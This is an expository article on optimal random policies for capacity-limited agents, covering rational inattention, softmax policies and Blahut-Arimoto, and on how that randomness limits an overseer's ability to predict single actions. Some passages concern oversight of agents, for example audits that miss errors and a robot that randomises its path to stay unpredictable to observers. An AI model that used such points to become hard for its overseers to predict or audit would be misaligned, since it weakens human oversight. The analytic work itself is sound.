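# Random optimal policies under capacity limits, and what they let an overseer predict

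## Background: limited information, random choice and the overseer's question

A capacity-limited agent is a person, animal or computer program whose actions can depend on only a limited amount of information about its situation. Researchers in economics, psychology and machine learning measure this limit in bits and work out how an agent under it should behave. In the standard model, the agent usually does best by drawing its action at random from a probability distribution that favours the more valuable actions. This randomness matters to anyone who oversees such an agent and wants to predict what it will do next.

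### States, actions, policies and values

*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) illustrates the vocabulary with the choice of what to eat for lunch. Suppose a canteen serves curry and salad every day and discounts one of them, each equally often. The state, s, is the situation the agent faces, which here is which dish is discounted that day. The action, a, is what the agent does, which here is ordering curry or salad. The value Q(s,a) is the reward the agent expects from taking action a in state s. For a diner who cares only about price, the discounted dish has value 1 and the other has value 0.

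Value here means value to the agent. The diner's doctor may rank the two dishes differently, and nothing in the mathematics makes the two rankings agree.

A policy, π(a|s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One diner reads the price board every day and always orders the cheap dish. Another only glances at it and gets the cheap dish nine times in ten. Both have a policy, since a policy can be random. Their average rewards are 1 and 0.9.

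Averaging a policy over the states gives the marginal action distribution, P(a) = Σ P(s)π(a|s), which is how often the agent takes each action overall. Both diners order curry half the time and salad half the time, so someone who saw only the total orders of each dish could not tell the careful diner from the careless one.

### Uncertainty in bits

The limit on the agent comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s to analyse communication. In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, Tishby and Polani review the four quantities the argument uses.

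Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone has seen it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin 1 bit, and a fair die log₂ 6, or about 2.585 bits. A bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.469 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows a second variable Y:

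H(X|Y) = −Σ p(y) Σ p(x|y) log₂ p(x|y)

A friend rolls a fair die behind a screen and tells you only whether the number is odd or even. Three faces remain possible, so your remaining uncertainty is log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits.

Mutual information is the difference between the two, the uncertainty that knowing Y removes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The odd-or-even report therefore provides 1 bit of information about the roll. A report on whether the die shows a six provides only about 0.65 bits, because the answer is usually no and a "no" rules out only one face. Mutual information is the same in both directions, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent.

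KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution p departs from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

Someone who records tosses of the bent coin in a code designed for a fair one wastes 0.531 bits per toss, which is D(p‖q) with p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5). If the coin is fair and the code is designed for the bent one, the waste is 0.737 bits. The asymmetry also matters for rare events, because the divergence is infinite if q gives probability zero to something that can happen under p, however rarely.

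Some authors use natural logarithms, and their unit is the nat. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

### A policy as a channel

*Rational inattention* (Sims, 2005) defines a communication channel as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, and a probability for each output given each input. A policy fits this definition, with states as inputs, actions as outputs, and π(a|s) as the probability of each action given each state.

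In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) split action selection into two steps. The agent first encodes the state in memory as a codeword, then maps the codeword onto an action. If two states share a codeword, the agent has to treat them alike.

The mutual information between states and actions goes by the name of policy complexity:

I(S;A) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) log₂ [π(a|s)/P(a)]

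The formula takes the KL divergence between the agent's action distribution in each state and its overall action distribution, then averages this over states. The careful diner's policy has a complexity of 1 bit, since the price board settles a choice that would otherwise look like a fair coin toss. The careless diner's policy has a complexity of 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, and that of a diner who never looks at the board has a complexity of zero. Gershman and Lai (2021), in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, describe policy complexity as the average number of bits needed to encode the policy with arbitrarily small error, so it also measures the memory that the policy takes up.

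The capacity limit, C, is the highest policy complexity an agent can sustain, in bits per decision. This differs slightly from Shannon's usage, in which an engineer computes the capacity of a fixed channel, such as a cable, by varying the signals. Here the frequency of each state is fixed and the agent chooses the channel, which is its policy, subject to I(S;A) ≤ C. With C = 0.531 bits, an agent can follow the careless diner's policy but not the careful diner's. Policy compression means making a policy depend less on the state so that it fits under the limit.

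Lai and Gershman distinguish policy complexity, which is measured in bits, from the number of operations a computation takes and the amount of data an agent needs in order to learn. A chess player might study for a month, settle on one opening move and then play it in every game. That takes a lot of computation, but the policy complexity for that move is zero. So a low capacity limit does not mean a weak or slow mind. Sims adds that the model suits information that is already available but that the agent cannot fully take in. It is less suited to information that must first be gathered. Commissioning a clinical trial and stepping outside to check for rain can each yield one bit, if the odds beforehand are even, so counting bits doesn't help compare their costs.

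### Where the idea comes from

Economists came to limited information by trying to explain why people and firms respond late and somewhat erratically to news that is available to everyone. Standard models accounted for this with a collection of special costs and delays. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, replaced these with a single constraint: actions can depend on observations only through a channel of finite capacity. The inattention is "rational" because the agent chooses what to attend to. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, give the example of a manager setting a price. A manager with full information would pick the single best price for each state of the market, but one with limited attention in effect chooses how likely each price is in each state, and so which mistakes to make more often.

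The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward, finds the best policy without accounting for the information needed to carry it out. Tishby and Polani, who came from information theory, added a running total of that information alongside the running total of future reward and derived a method for trading one against the other.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start with a single gas molecule in a box. Pushing it into a fraction p of the volume fixes −log p bits and requires work proportional to that number of bits. Setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions also fixes bits, though a train requires far more work per bit. They then treat a decision as a change of this kind, from the probabilities the agent starts with to the ones it ends with, and penalize the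 KL divergence between the two. Moving from an even split to 90/10 gives a divergence of 0.531 bits.

That charge is close to policy complexity and easily confused with it. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025) show in *Decision, Inference, and Information* that, for a fixed starting distribution π₀, the average KL charge equals I(S;A) + D(P(a)‖π₀), where I(S;A) is the policy complexity and P(a) is how often the agent takes each action overall. A diner who orders curry nine days in ten whatever the board shows has zero policy complexity, but has a KL charge of 0.531 bits if π₀ is split evenly between two dishes. The two measures are equal only when π₀ matches P(a). The version with a fixed starting distribution is relevant in practice, as Sweeney and colleagues note that Cicero, an AI system that played the strategy game Diplomacy, used a related KL method.

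Psychologists used the channel picture to explain how people choose when there is too much to remember. Gershman and Lai applied it to choices by people with schizophrenia and by healthy volunteers. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) credit the policy compression framework to another paper by Lai and Gershman, published in 2021, and connect it to rational inattention. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, survey much of this work and find that it shares the problem of getting as much value as possible while keeping the information that passes from states to actions under a limit.

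The solution also has a common form, a softmax policy, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its value. The inverse temperature, β, sets how strongly differences in value affect the choice, so a higher β means less randomness. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) uses this to define an economic agent as a channel of finite capacity, on a scale from pure habit to the textbook perfect maximiser, whose capacity is infinite. The mathematics does not depend on accepting this bold definition.

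### A two-state task

Most consequences of a capacity limit already appear in a task with two states and two actions. For example, a clerk might handle forms, of which nine in ten are in order and one in ten is faulty. The clerk should pass the forms that are in order and return the faulty ones.

| | How often | Value of action 1 (pass) | Value of action 2 (send back) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 (form in order) | 90% | 1 | 0 |
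| State 2 (faulty form) | 10% | 0 | 1 |

The states have the same entropy as the bent coin, 0.469 bits. A clerk who always takes the correct action has a policy complexity of 0.469 bits too, because the action always matches the state. A capacity of 0.469 bits or more therefore doesn't restrict the clerk, while a clerk with zero capacity cannot respond to the form. At capacities in between, the clerk can respond to the form but cannot always take the correct action.

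The payoffs Q(s,a) reflect the clerk's preferences, under which a mistake on a faulty form is no worse than a mistake on a good one. The clerk's supervisor might care much more about the faulty forms.

### Simpler, but easier to predict?

An overseer is a person or system that watches an agent and may have to correct or stop it. A limited agent responds to fewer features of its situation, so we might naturally expect an overseer to predict it more easily.

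*Robust Predictable Control* (2021), a machine-learning paper about agents that use few bits, points out that if an agent ignores 99.9% of the bits it receives, corrupting a randomly chosen one will probably not change what it does. Such an agent also prefers situations that unfold predictably, because they take fewer bits to handle, and this preference makes its behaviour easier to model.

The trouble is visible in a rearrangement of the definition of mutual information:

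H(A) = I(S;A) + H(A|S)

The left side is the overall uncertainty about the agent's actions. The capacity limit restricts I(S;A), the part that the state accounts for, but not H(A|S), the uncertainty about the action that remains for an overseer who knows both the state and the policy. Suppose two diners never look at the price board. One always orders curry, and the other tosses a fair coin to choose. Both have zero policy complexity, but an overseer can predict the first diner's order with certainty and can only guess the second's, even after long study. Low complexity alone does not determine which diner a limited agent will resemble. However, Ortega and Braun conclude that limited resources lead to random choice, and Maćkowiak and colleagues list random mistakes first among the implications of rational inattention.

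Over 200 lunches, the canteen can expect the coin-tossing diner to order curry about 100 times, give or take 7 or so, and can buy ingredients accordingly. This is distribution-level predictability, the ability to predict how often each action will occur. The canteen has no action-level predictability, which is the ability to predict which action will occur on a given occasion. Frequencies are enough for buying ingredients, but they are of little help to an overseer who must step in before one particular action.

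All this assumes that the overseer knows the policy, but a real overseer often has to infer it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI as weakly predictable in a context if an observer can rule out at least one decision under every internal world model that fits the AI's past behaviour. If the AI maximises only approximately, some alternative must beat the excluded decision by more than a set margin under every one of those models. The observer's uncertainty in this case is about what the agent believes, and better knowledge of the agent would reduce it, but even full knowledge of the policy would not reduce H(A|S).

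The difference matters most for uncommon actions. Suppose two clerks each send back 10% of forms. The first reads every form and returns exactly the faulty ones, so H(A|S) is zero. The second returns one form in ten at random without reading any, so H(A|S) is 0.469 bits. (The second clerk is right on 82% of forms, whereas passing every form would be right on 90%.) A tally of their decisions would not distinguish them. When the second clerk returns a good form, that is a rare draw, an unlikely action produced by chance in an ordinary state. When the first clerk returns a faulty form, the cause is a rare state, an unusual situation in which the agent acts differently, here with certainty. A supervisor who can spot faulty forms in advance can predict every return the first clerk makes, but can give each form only a one-in-ten chance of being returned by the second.

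## Why the best policy under a capacity limit is usually random

An agent doing its best may still choose some actions at random, because a policy that sometimes confuses two states uses less information than one that always tells them apart. Under a tight capacity limit, that saving can outweigh the mistakes. Randomness doesn't always help, though. The clerk who returned one form in ten at random would have done better by passing everything.

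### What confusing two states saves

Suppose the clerk has a capacity of 0.2 bits per form. With two states and two actions, there are only four deterministic policies. Passing every form is right 90% of the time, returning every form is right 10% of the time, and neither uses any information. Sorting every form correctly uses 0.469 bits, as does sorting every form incorrectly, so both policies exceed the limit. A clerk who is not allowed to randomise therefore does best by passing every form, which leaves the 0.2 bits unused.

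Suppose instead that the clerk returns each faulty form with probability 0.53 and never returns a good one. This policy mixes 53% correct sorting with 47% automatic passing, so its average reward is 0.53 × 1 + 0.47 × 0.9 = 0.953. It uses 0.199 bits of information, which is less than the weighted average for the two policies, 0.53 × 0.469 + 0.47 × 0 = 0.249 bits. The mixture uses less because a passed form may now be either good or faulty, so the action reveals less about the form.

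Reward is linear in the policy and mutual information is convex. So a blend of two policies earns exactly the average of their rewards but uses at most the average of their information, and usually less.

The saving depends on the standard model's assumption that the agent can blur its perception in any way it likes. A clerk who studies 53% of the forms closely and ignores the rest still takes in 0.249 bits per form. To manage on 0.199 bits, the clerk has to see every form through a blur that hides about half of the faults.

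### Deriving the policy

The agent wants the highest average reward, Σ P(s)π(a|s)Q(s,a), that it can get from a policy with I(S;A) ≤ C. The usual tool for such a problem is a Lagrangian, a single expression that combines the goal with a charge for using the limited resource. Lai and Gershman write it as

β Σ P(s)π(a|s)Q(s,a) − I(S;A)

plus terms that make the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The multiplier β sets how heavily reward counts against information.

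At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another in any state must leave this expression unchanged. A small increase in π(a|s) raises the reward part at the rate P(s)·βQ(s,a) and the information part at the rate P(s)·ln[π(a|s)/P(a)]. It also changes P(a), which appears in the formula for every other state, but to first order those effects cancel. The agent can therefore behave locally as though each state were a separate problem in which it weighs reward against departure from its own average behaviour, as Engh (2026) points out in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*.

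The balance between any two actions the agent uses then requires that

βQ(s,a) − ln[π(a|s)/P(a)] = a number that depends only on s

and solving for the policy gives

π(a|s) = P(a)·exp(βQ(s,a)) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ P(a′)·exp(βQ(s,a′))

Z(s) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the formula uses natural exponentials, information is measured in nats, so the clerk's 0.2 bits are 0.139 nats.

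This is a softmax policy with one addition, the factor P(a), which is the policy's own average over states. The addition is easiest to see in the odds between two actions:

π(a|s)/π(a′|s) = [P(a)/P(a′)] · exp(β[Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)])

To set the odds of choosing one action over another, the agent starts with the odds given by its overall habits and multiplies them by a factor that depends on the difference in value between the two actions. When β is low, the choice depends mostly on habit, so the policy is nearly the same in every state. As β rises, the choice depends more on the actions' values in the current state.

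In this model, the task and the capacity together determine β, so it is not a separate trait of the agent. Lai and Gershman note that 1/β is the slope of the curve of best reward against policy complexity, or the extra reward per added nat. For the clerk at 0.2 bits, the slope is 0.33 per nat, or about 0.23 per bit. In general, no formula gives β directly from C.

### The Blahut-Arimoto iteration

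The solution is circular, because the policy depends on P(a) and P(a) is the average of the policy. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which engineers devised in 1972 for communication channels, deals with this by repetition:

1. Choose a value of β and a starting guess for P(a) that gives every action some probability.
2. Compute π(a|s) from the formula.
3. Average π(a|s) over the states to get a new P(a).
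4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until P(a) stops changing.

For the clerk, with β = 3.03 and an even starting split, successive values of P(action 1) are 0.50, 0.86, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, settling at about 0.94. The resulting policy is the best one for that β. To find the policy for a given capacity, one runs the procedure for a range of β values and picks the value at which I(S;A) equals C.

The iteration works because, in the relation that Sweeney and colleagues use, a policy's KL penalty is lowest, and equal to its complexity, when the starting distribution matches how often the agent takes each action overall. Step 2 finds the best policy for the current starting distribution, and step 3 replaces that distribution with the one that minimizes the policy's penalty. Neither step can make the agent worse off. Engh interprets the update as a form of gradient ascent, in which each action's overall probability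 rises or falls depending on whether using it more would benefit the agent.

The procedure is implausible as a description of how a person or animal decides. Lai and Gershman point out that it requires the agent to know Q(s,a) already and to sum over every state, which is impractical when there are many states. Their model of human learning replaces the exact P(a) with a running average of past action probabilities.

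### The clerk's best policy at 0.2 bits

With two states the iteration is not strictly necessary, and the solution is β ≈ 3.03, with P(action 1) ≈ 0.94. The policy is:

| | Pass | Return |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 (form in order) | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| State 2 (faulty form) | 43.2% | 56.8% |

The odds formula reproduces these figures. Overall, the clerk passes forms at odds of 15.8 to 1. Since e^3.03 is about 20.8, a difference in value of 1 multiplies or divides these odds by 20.8. For a form in order, the odds of passing rise to about 328 to 1. For a faulty form, they fall to 0.76 to 1, so the clerk returns it slightly more often than not. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 43.2%, or about 4.6%, compared with 10% for the best deterministic policy within the limit.

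Under this policy, the clerk is right 99.7% of the time in state 1 but only about 57% of the time in state 2, even though both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the clerk. The accuracies differ because the two states are not equally common. If half the forms were faulty, the same 0.2 bits would make the clerk right about 76% of the time in each state.

The clerk is equally likely to be wrong when passing a form as when returning one. Of the forms the clerk passes, 4.6% are faulty, and of the forms the clerk returns, 4.6% are in order. *Rational Inattention Lecture 2* (Dean, 2022) shows that every action the agent takes is equally likely to be right in any task where exactly one action is good and all good actions have the same payoff. A supervisor who audited only the returned forms would find that over 95% of them were correctly returned, and would not learn that the clerk had passed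 43% of the faulty ones.

The best policy also returns a few good forms, which the 53% blend never did. If the clerk never returned a good form, every returned form would certainly be faulty, and that certainty takes many bits. By wrongly returning 0.3% of good forms, the clerk catches 57% of the faulty ones instead of 53%.

### The same formula in economics

Economists reached this policy by studying consumer choice. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay consider a person who must pick one of several actions without knowing their exact payoffs. The person first chooses a signal, which can depend on the payoffs in any way, then observes it and takes the action that looks best. Each nat of information reduces the person's net payoff by λ, and there is no cap on how much information the person can acquire.

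They first remove the signal from the problem. If two different signals led to the same action, the person would have processed extra information to tell them apart and gained nothing, so under the best strategy each action corresponds to a single belief. The information in the signal then equals I(S;A). The rest of the derivation is the same as above and gives the same policy, with β = 1/λ.

When nothing distinguishes the actions in advance, P(a) is the same for all of them and cancels out. The formula then reduces to the multinomial logit, which economists commonly use to model which product people buy or which candidate they vote for. One older justification for the logit is that each payoff includes random noise, which is assumed to follow a particular "extreme value" distribution. Matějka and McKay remark that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason for that assumption.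 They derive the logit from a limit on information instead, but they assume that mutual information is the right measure of the processing a decision requires.

This version also shows more clearly where the randomness comes from. At 0.2 bits, the clerk gets a blurred impression of the form, becomes either 95.4% sure that it is good or 95.4% sure that it is faulty, and acts accordingly. Chance affects which impression the clerk gets, but the clerk does not choose at random after that. The action looks random to an observer who sees the form but not the impression.

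A price and a cap on information lead to the same formula in any single task, because a cap creates what economists call a shadow price. But the kind of limit determines whether an agent becomes more careful when the stakes rise. Suppose we double all the clerk's rewards. With a cap of 0.2 bits, β halves and the clerk's behaviour stays exactly the same. With a price of 0.33 per nat, the clerk would use more information, and the error rate would fall from 4.6% to about 0.2%.

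The factor P(a) also makes the policy sensitive to the whole set of options. Matějka and McKay give an example with two states. A safe action always yields ½, and a second action yields 1 in an unlikely state and 0 otherwise. If that state is unlikely enough, the person takes the safe action without investigating. Now add a third action that brings a large gain in the common state and an equally large loss in the unlikely one. Learning about the state is now worthwhile, and what the person learns sometimes makes the second action look best. Adding an option has therefore made an existing one more likely to be chosen, which cannot happen under an ordinary logit with fixed values. Dean notes more generally that the two models can match in one choice problem and still make very different predictions across problems. An observer who measures choice frequencies with one set of options may therefore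 predict them poorly for another.

### Where the randomness disappears

It is tempting to conclude that the less capacity an agent has, the more randomly it behaves. Arumugam and colleagues describe the general pattern in this literature in similar terms, with higher-entropy policies at very low capacity and a gradual approach to the best unlimited policy as capacity rises. The clerk's task only partly fits this pattern:

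| Capacity (bits) | β | Forms returned | Right on good forms | Right on faulty forms | Overall errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 or less | 0% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 2.57 | 3.4% | 99.7% | 31.6% | 7.1% |
| 0.2 | 3.03 | 6.0% | 99.7% | 56.8% | 4.6% |
| 0.3 | 3.66 | 7.9% | 99.8% | 76.9% | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 4.79 | 9.3% | 99.9% | 92.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.469 | unbounded | 10% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

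The best policy is random only when capacity is between zero and about 0.47 bits. At zero capacity, the clerk must treat all forms alike. Passing each form with probability p earns 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1, so the best policy is to pass every form (action 1). At about 0.47 bits, the best policy is again deterministic, and it handles every form correctly.

With zero capacity, an agent whose softmax includes P(a) takes whichever action is best on average. Without P(a), a softmax with β = 0 chooses evenly among all the actions, which would make the clerk wrong half the time. The agent with P(a) is indifferent only if two actions tie for best, as curry and salad did for the diner who never looked at the price board, and even then it doesn't have to choose at random.

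### Actions that the agent never takes

If P(a) is zero, the formula gives that action zero probability in every state, even though a softmax seems to give every action some chance. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* describes this as a 2017 equivalence result in which an unused option effectively has a payoff of minus infinity.

Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, established which actions an optimal agent ever uses. The condition, which Dean's lecture also sets out, is that for every available action

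Σ P(s)·exp(βQ(s,a)) / Z(s) ≤ 1

with equality for every action that has positive probability. The sum on the left has a concrete meaning: it is the factor by which one round of Blahut-Arimoto multiplies P(a). If the factor is 1, the action keeps its share. If it is below 1, the action shrinks towards zero round after round. A factor above 1 means that the agent is using the action too little, so its current policy is not yet the best.

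We can use this to find out when the clerk stops returning forms. If the clerk always passes, Z is e^β for a good form and 1 for a faulty one. The condition for leaving action 2 unused is then

0.9e^(−β) + 0.1e^β ≤ 1

Writing x for e^β and multiplying through by 10x turns this into (x − 1)(x − 9) ≤ 0. Since β cannot be negative, action 2 has probability zero whenever e^β ≤ 9, or β ≤ ln 9 ≈ 2.20. The number 9 is the odds that a form is in order, and returning a form can be worthwhile only if a difference in value can outweigh those odds. Above the threshold, Dean's formulas give P(action 2) = (0.1e^β − 0.9)/(e^β − 1), which is about 0.06 at β = 3.03.

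The inequality for unused actions is needed because the softmax formula alone has too many solutions. Dean notes that choosing any single option with certainty satisfies the formula. "Always return the form" is one such policy, and only the inequality rules it out, even though it is wrong 90% of the time.

If the clerk's objective includes a penalty for each unit of information used, the threshold is 0.455 per nat (about 0.32 per bit). At or above that penalty, the clerk uses no information and passes everything. A clerk with a fixed capacity above zero always has some information to use, so in this task β stays above ln 9 and the clerk still sometimes takes action 2.

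With more actions, the best policy may never use some of them, even at a positive capacity. Suppose a repairer knows a machine has one of four faults, with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. Each fault has its own remedy, which is worth 1 if it matches the fault and 0 otherwise. Identifying the fault every time would take 1.37 bits. Dean's cut-off rule for such tasks implies that the best policy uses only the first two remedies until capacity exceeds about 0.44 bits, even though the third is right for 8% of machines. It then adds the third remedy, and adds the fourth only above about 0.95 bits.

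Matějka and McKay give an example in which the ignored option is as good on average as the others. A traveller can take a red bus, a blue bus or a train. Each bus is equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0), and the train is always worth ½. If the buses' speeds have a correlation of −0.5, both are slow one time in eight, and the train is the best choice in those cases. But at an information price of 0.4, the optimal traveller uses all the available attention to choose between the buses and never takes the train.

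Matějka and McKay prove that if an optimal policy under a capacity limit ever uses an action, it uses that action with positive probability in every state where the action's payoff is finite. So a clerk with a capacity of 0.2 bits who follows such a policy and ever returns a faulty form must also sometimes return a good one.

Actions can also go unused under information costs other than mutual information. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) derives a similar condition for a wider family of costs. But the result depends on the agent being free to choose its own P(a). In *Inattention to States and Characteristics*, Engh (2026) adds a second penalty for departing from a fixed baseline distribution, such as how common each kind of insurance contract is on the market. The optimum is then unique and gives positive probability to every option in the baseline. In the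 extreme case only the baseline matters, and the policy is a softmax built on a fixed reference, a form also used in training AI systems. At β = 2, such a policy with an even reference would return 12% of the clerk's good forms, whereas the policy with a freely chosen P(a) returns none.

### Whether the agent needs chance at all

Mutual information has so far been the measure of how much capacity the agent uses. The main justification for this measure is a theorem about large batches, which also weakens the case that the agent itself must be random. In the version in Dean's lecture, an encoder maps n states together to a message of nR bits, and a decoder turns the message into n outputs. As n grows, the lowest rate R that keeps the average loss at or below a given level approaches the minimum mutual information for that level.

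For the clerk, this would mean reading a very large batch of forms, compressing what matters into 0.2 bits per form, and making all the decisions from that summary. The error rate could come as close as we like to 4.6%. A fixed codebook is enough, so no step has to be random. The decision on one form depends on the other forms in the batch, and it looks random only to someone who considers that form alone. An agent that must respond to each state as it arrives can't use this method.

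Changing the cost can remove the randomness altogether. Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, study the compression of a signal X into a code T that should stay informative about some other variable. The usual method charges for the mutual information I(X;T). They charge for the entropy of the code, H(T), instead. The difference between the two is

H(T) − I(X;T) = H(T|X)

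which is the randomness in the encoding itself. Under the mutual-information charge this noise is subtracted from the cost, so a noisy encoder gets a discount. Under the entropy charge the discount is gone, and the solution assigns each signal to one code with certainty.

Strouse and Schwab reach this result in "The Deterministic Information Bottleneck" through a family of cost functions, H(T) − αH(T|X), that runs from mutual information at α = 1 to entropy at α = 0. As α shrinks to 0, the softmax in the solution becomes steeper until it picks a single code for each input. They warn that the limit of these solutions need not solve the limiting problem, though they would be surprised if it did not. A more direct argument applies to an agent choosing among actions with fixed values. Reward is linear in the policy and entropy is concave, so reward minus an entropy penalty is convex. It therefore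 reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of policies, and the corners are the deterministic policies.

A clerk penalized for entropy therefore switches abruptly from one deterministic policy to the other. Above a penalty of about 0.21 per bit, the clerk passes every form, and below it, the clerk sorts every form correctly. With a penalty on mutual information instead, the clerk starts to return forms once the penalty falls below 0.32 per bit and gradually becomes more accurate as the penalty falls further.

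This holds for a penalty on entropy, but with a hard cap the best policy can be random again. If the entropy of the clerk's actions is capped at 0.2 bits, the clerk can return at most about 3.1% of forms. The best policy is to return 31% of faulty forms, chosen at random, and no good ones. That policy is right on 93.1% of forms, compared with 90% for the only useful deterministic policy under the cap. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020), a review of such methods, avoids the issue by allowing only deterministic functions in its definition of the capped problem.

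If the limit is instead on the number of codewords, a deterministic policy can be optimal. *Hard Clusters Maximize Mutual Information* (2016) proves that when the number of clusters is limited, at least one best solution assigns every item to a cluster with certainty. Similarly, an agent that can tell apart only k kinds of situation and whose values are fixed can do no better than to assign each state to one of k groups with certainty and take the best action for each group. This is because average reward is linear in the probabilities of assigning states to groups.

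The right measure of information depends on what is scarce. Strouse and Schwab associate mutual information with communication and entropy with representation, such as the number of neurons or synapses needed to store a signal. The practical difference between random and deterministic policies may also be smaller than the clerk's task suggests. The clerk has only four deterministic policies, none of which uses an intermediate amount of information, but hundreds of states can be grouped in vastly more ways. In Strouse and Schwab's tests on synthetic data with 256 possible signals, their deterministic codes did almost as well as random ones even when both were scored by the mutual-information measure. In a large task, randomness may therefore be strictly optimal and still add very little reward.

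### How the cost measure shapes the tail

The exponential shape of the softmax also comes from the choice of cost. Mutual information is built on Shannon's entropy, which is where the logarithm in the derivation came from, and solving for the policy turned that logarithm into an exponential. Dean points out that other entropies are available, such as the Tsallis entropy,

[1/(q − 1)]·(1 − Σ p^q)

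up to a constant, where q is a number other than 1. As q approaches 1, it becomes Shannon's entropy. Dean's lecture also shows how to substitute a different entropy into the cost of learning.

A simpler problem shows the effect on unlikely actions. It has one state and two actions, and the agent maximises its expected reward plus a bonus for the entropy of its choice. With Shannon entropy, the optimal policy is an ordinary softmax. With Tsallis entropy and q = 2, the probability of the worse action falls linearly as the gap in value between the actions grows, and reaches zero at a finite gap. With q = ½, it eventually falls only as the inverse square of the gap. The table compares the three, with each bonus scaled so that the agent takes the worse action 10% of the time when the gap is 1.

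| Gap in value | Shannon | Tsallis, q = 2 | Tsallis, q = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0 | 1.9% |
| 10 | about 3 in 10 billion | 0 | 0.2% |

Someone who watched these agents only at a gap of 1 could not tell them apart. At a gap of 10, one agent takes the worse action about once in 500 choices, another almost never does, and the third never does. So an estimate of how often a limited agent will take an action that is much worse for it depends heavily on the assumed form of the cost, and the choices it commonly faces provide little evidence about that form.

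Experiments on people give some reason to doubt the Shannon version. *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* reports that when the rewards for paying attention changed, participants' mistakes changed less than the model implies, and that costs based on a generalised entropy fitted better. However, *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) reports that laboratory experiments by Dean and Neligh found choices broadly consistent with people acquiring information optimally under some cost, without specifying the cost's form.

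## Predicting frequencies and predicting single actions

Predicting frequencies and predicting single actions need separate measures. A supervisor who knows the clerk's best policy at 0.2 bits can predict that the clerk will return about 6% of this month's forms, but can say only that the clerk is slightly more likely than not to return a particular faulty form.

### Measuring a forecast of frequencies

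Distribution-level predictability concerns how often each action occurs. The simplest measure of error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between forecast and observed frequencies:

½ Σ |forecast frequency of a − observed frequency of a|

*Empirical Coordination Subject to a Fidelity Criterion* (2019) studies how the members of a network coordinate their actions. Under its standard, the average distance between the observed frequencies and the desired ones must stay below a chosen level over a long enough sequence. If the supervisor expects 6% of forms to come back and the clerk returns 8%, the distance is 0.02. Shuffling the clerk's decisions would not change the distance, because it depends only on the counts.

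Calibration allows the forecast to vary from case to case. To check it, we take all the cases where the forecaster gave an action a 10% chance and see whether the action followed in about a tenth of them, then do the same for the other probabilities. A supervisor who gives every form a 6% chance of being returned is calibrated. A supervisor who gives good forms a 0.3% chance and faulty forms a 57% chance is also calibrated, and this forecast is far more useful.

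Being calibrated takes very little knowledge. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of a chess position with 20 legal moves. Someone who has never played chess can give each move a probability of 5% and be certain to be calibrated, because exactly one of the 20 will be played.

A model can also be accurate on average while making strange individual forecasts. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) describes a hypothetical model that projects risks for individual homes. Its projections would alarm the homeowners who saw them, but the model might still perform well if the errors averaged out over several hundred homes.

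### Measuring a forecast of single actions

For action-level predictability, the easiest measure is best-guess accuracy. The overseer names the likeliest action on each occasion, and we count how often that guess is right. An overseer who sees the state and knows the policy scores

Σ P(s)·max π(a|s)

where the maximum is over actions. This measure ignores how confident the overseer was, so it treats a 51% guess and a 99% guess alike.

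Log loss takes confidence into account. If the overseer gave probability q to the action that then occurred, the loss is −log₂ q bits. A probability of 90% costs 0.15 bits, 50% costs 1 bit, and one in a million costs about 20 bits. A probability of zero costs infinitely many. For an overseer whose forecast in state s is q(a|s),

average log loss = H(A|S) + Σ P(s)·D(π(·|s)‖q(·|s))

The KL divergence is the extra expected loss from a wrong forecast, and better knowledge of the policy can reduce it to zero. The remaining loss, H(A|S), is the lowest that anyone who sees only the state can achieve on average. Lai and Gershman use H(A|S) to measure how random people's choices are.

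*Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) computes policies that make a robot's path as unpredictable as possible to an observer while the robot still completes its mission. The robot randomises deliberately, for security, whereas a capacity-limited agent randomises because this reduces the information it has to process. An observer faces the same difficulty with both.

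The heavy penalty for near-zero probabilities matters in practice. The chess model in *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* uses computer evaluations of moves and a profile of the player's skill to give every legal move a probability. An expanded version produced fits 5 to 50 times sharper, but it also gave near-zero probability to some moves that players made. So a forecaster can improve on aggregate measures while becoming badly wrong about particular actions.

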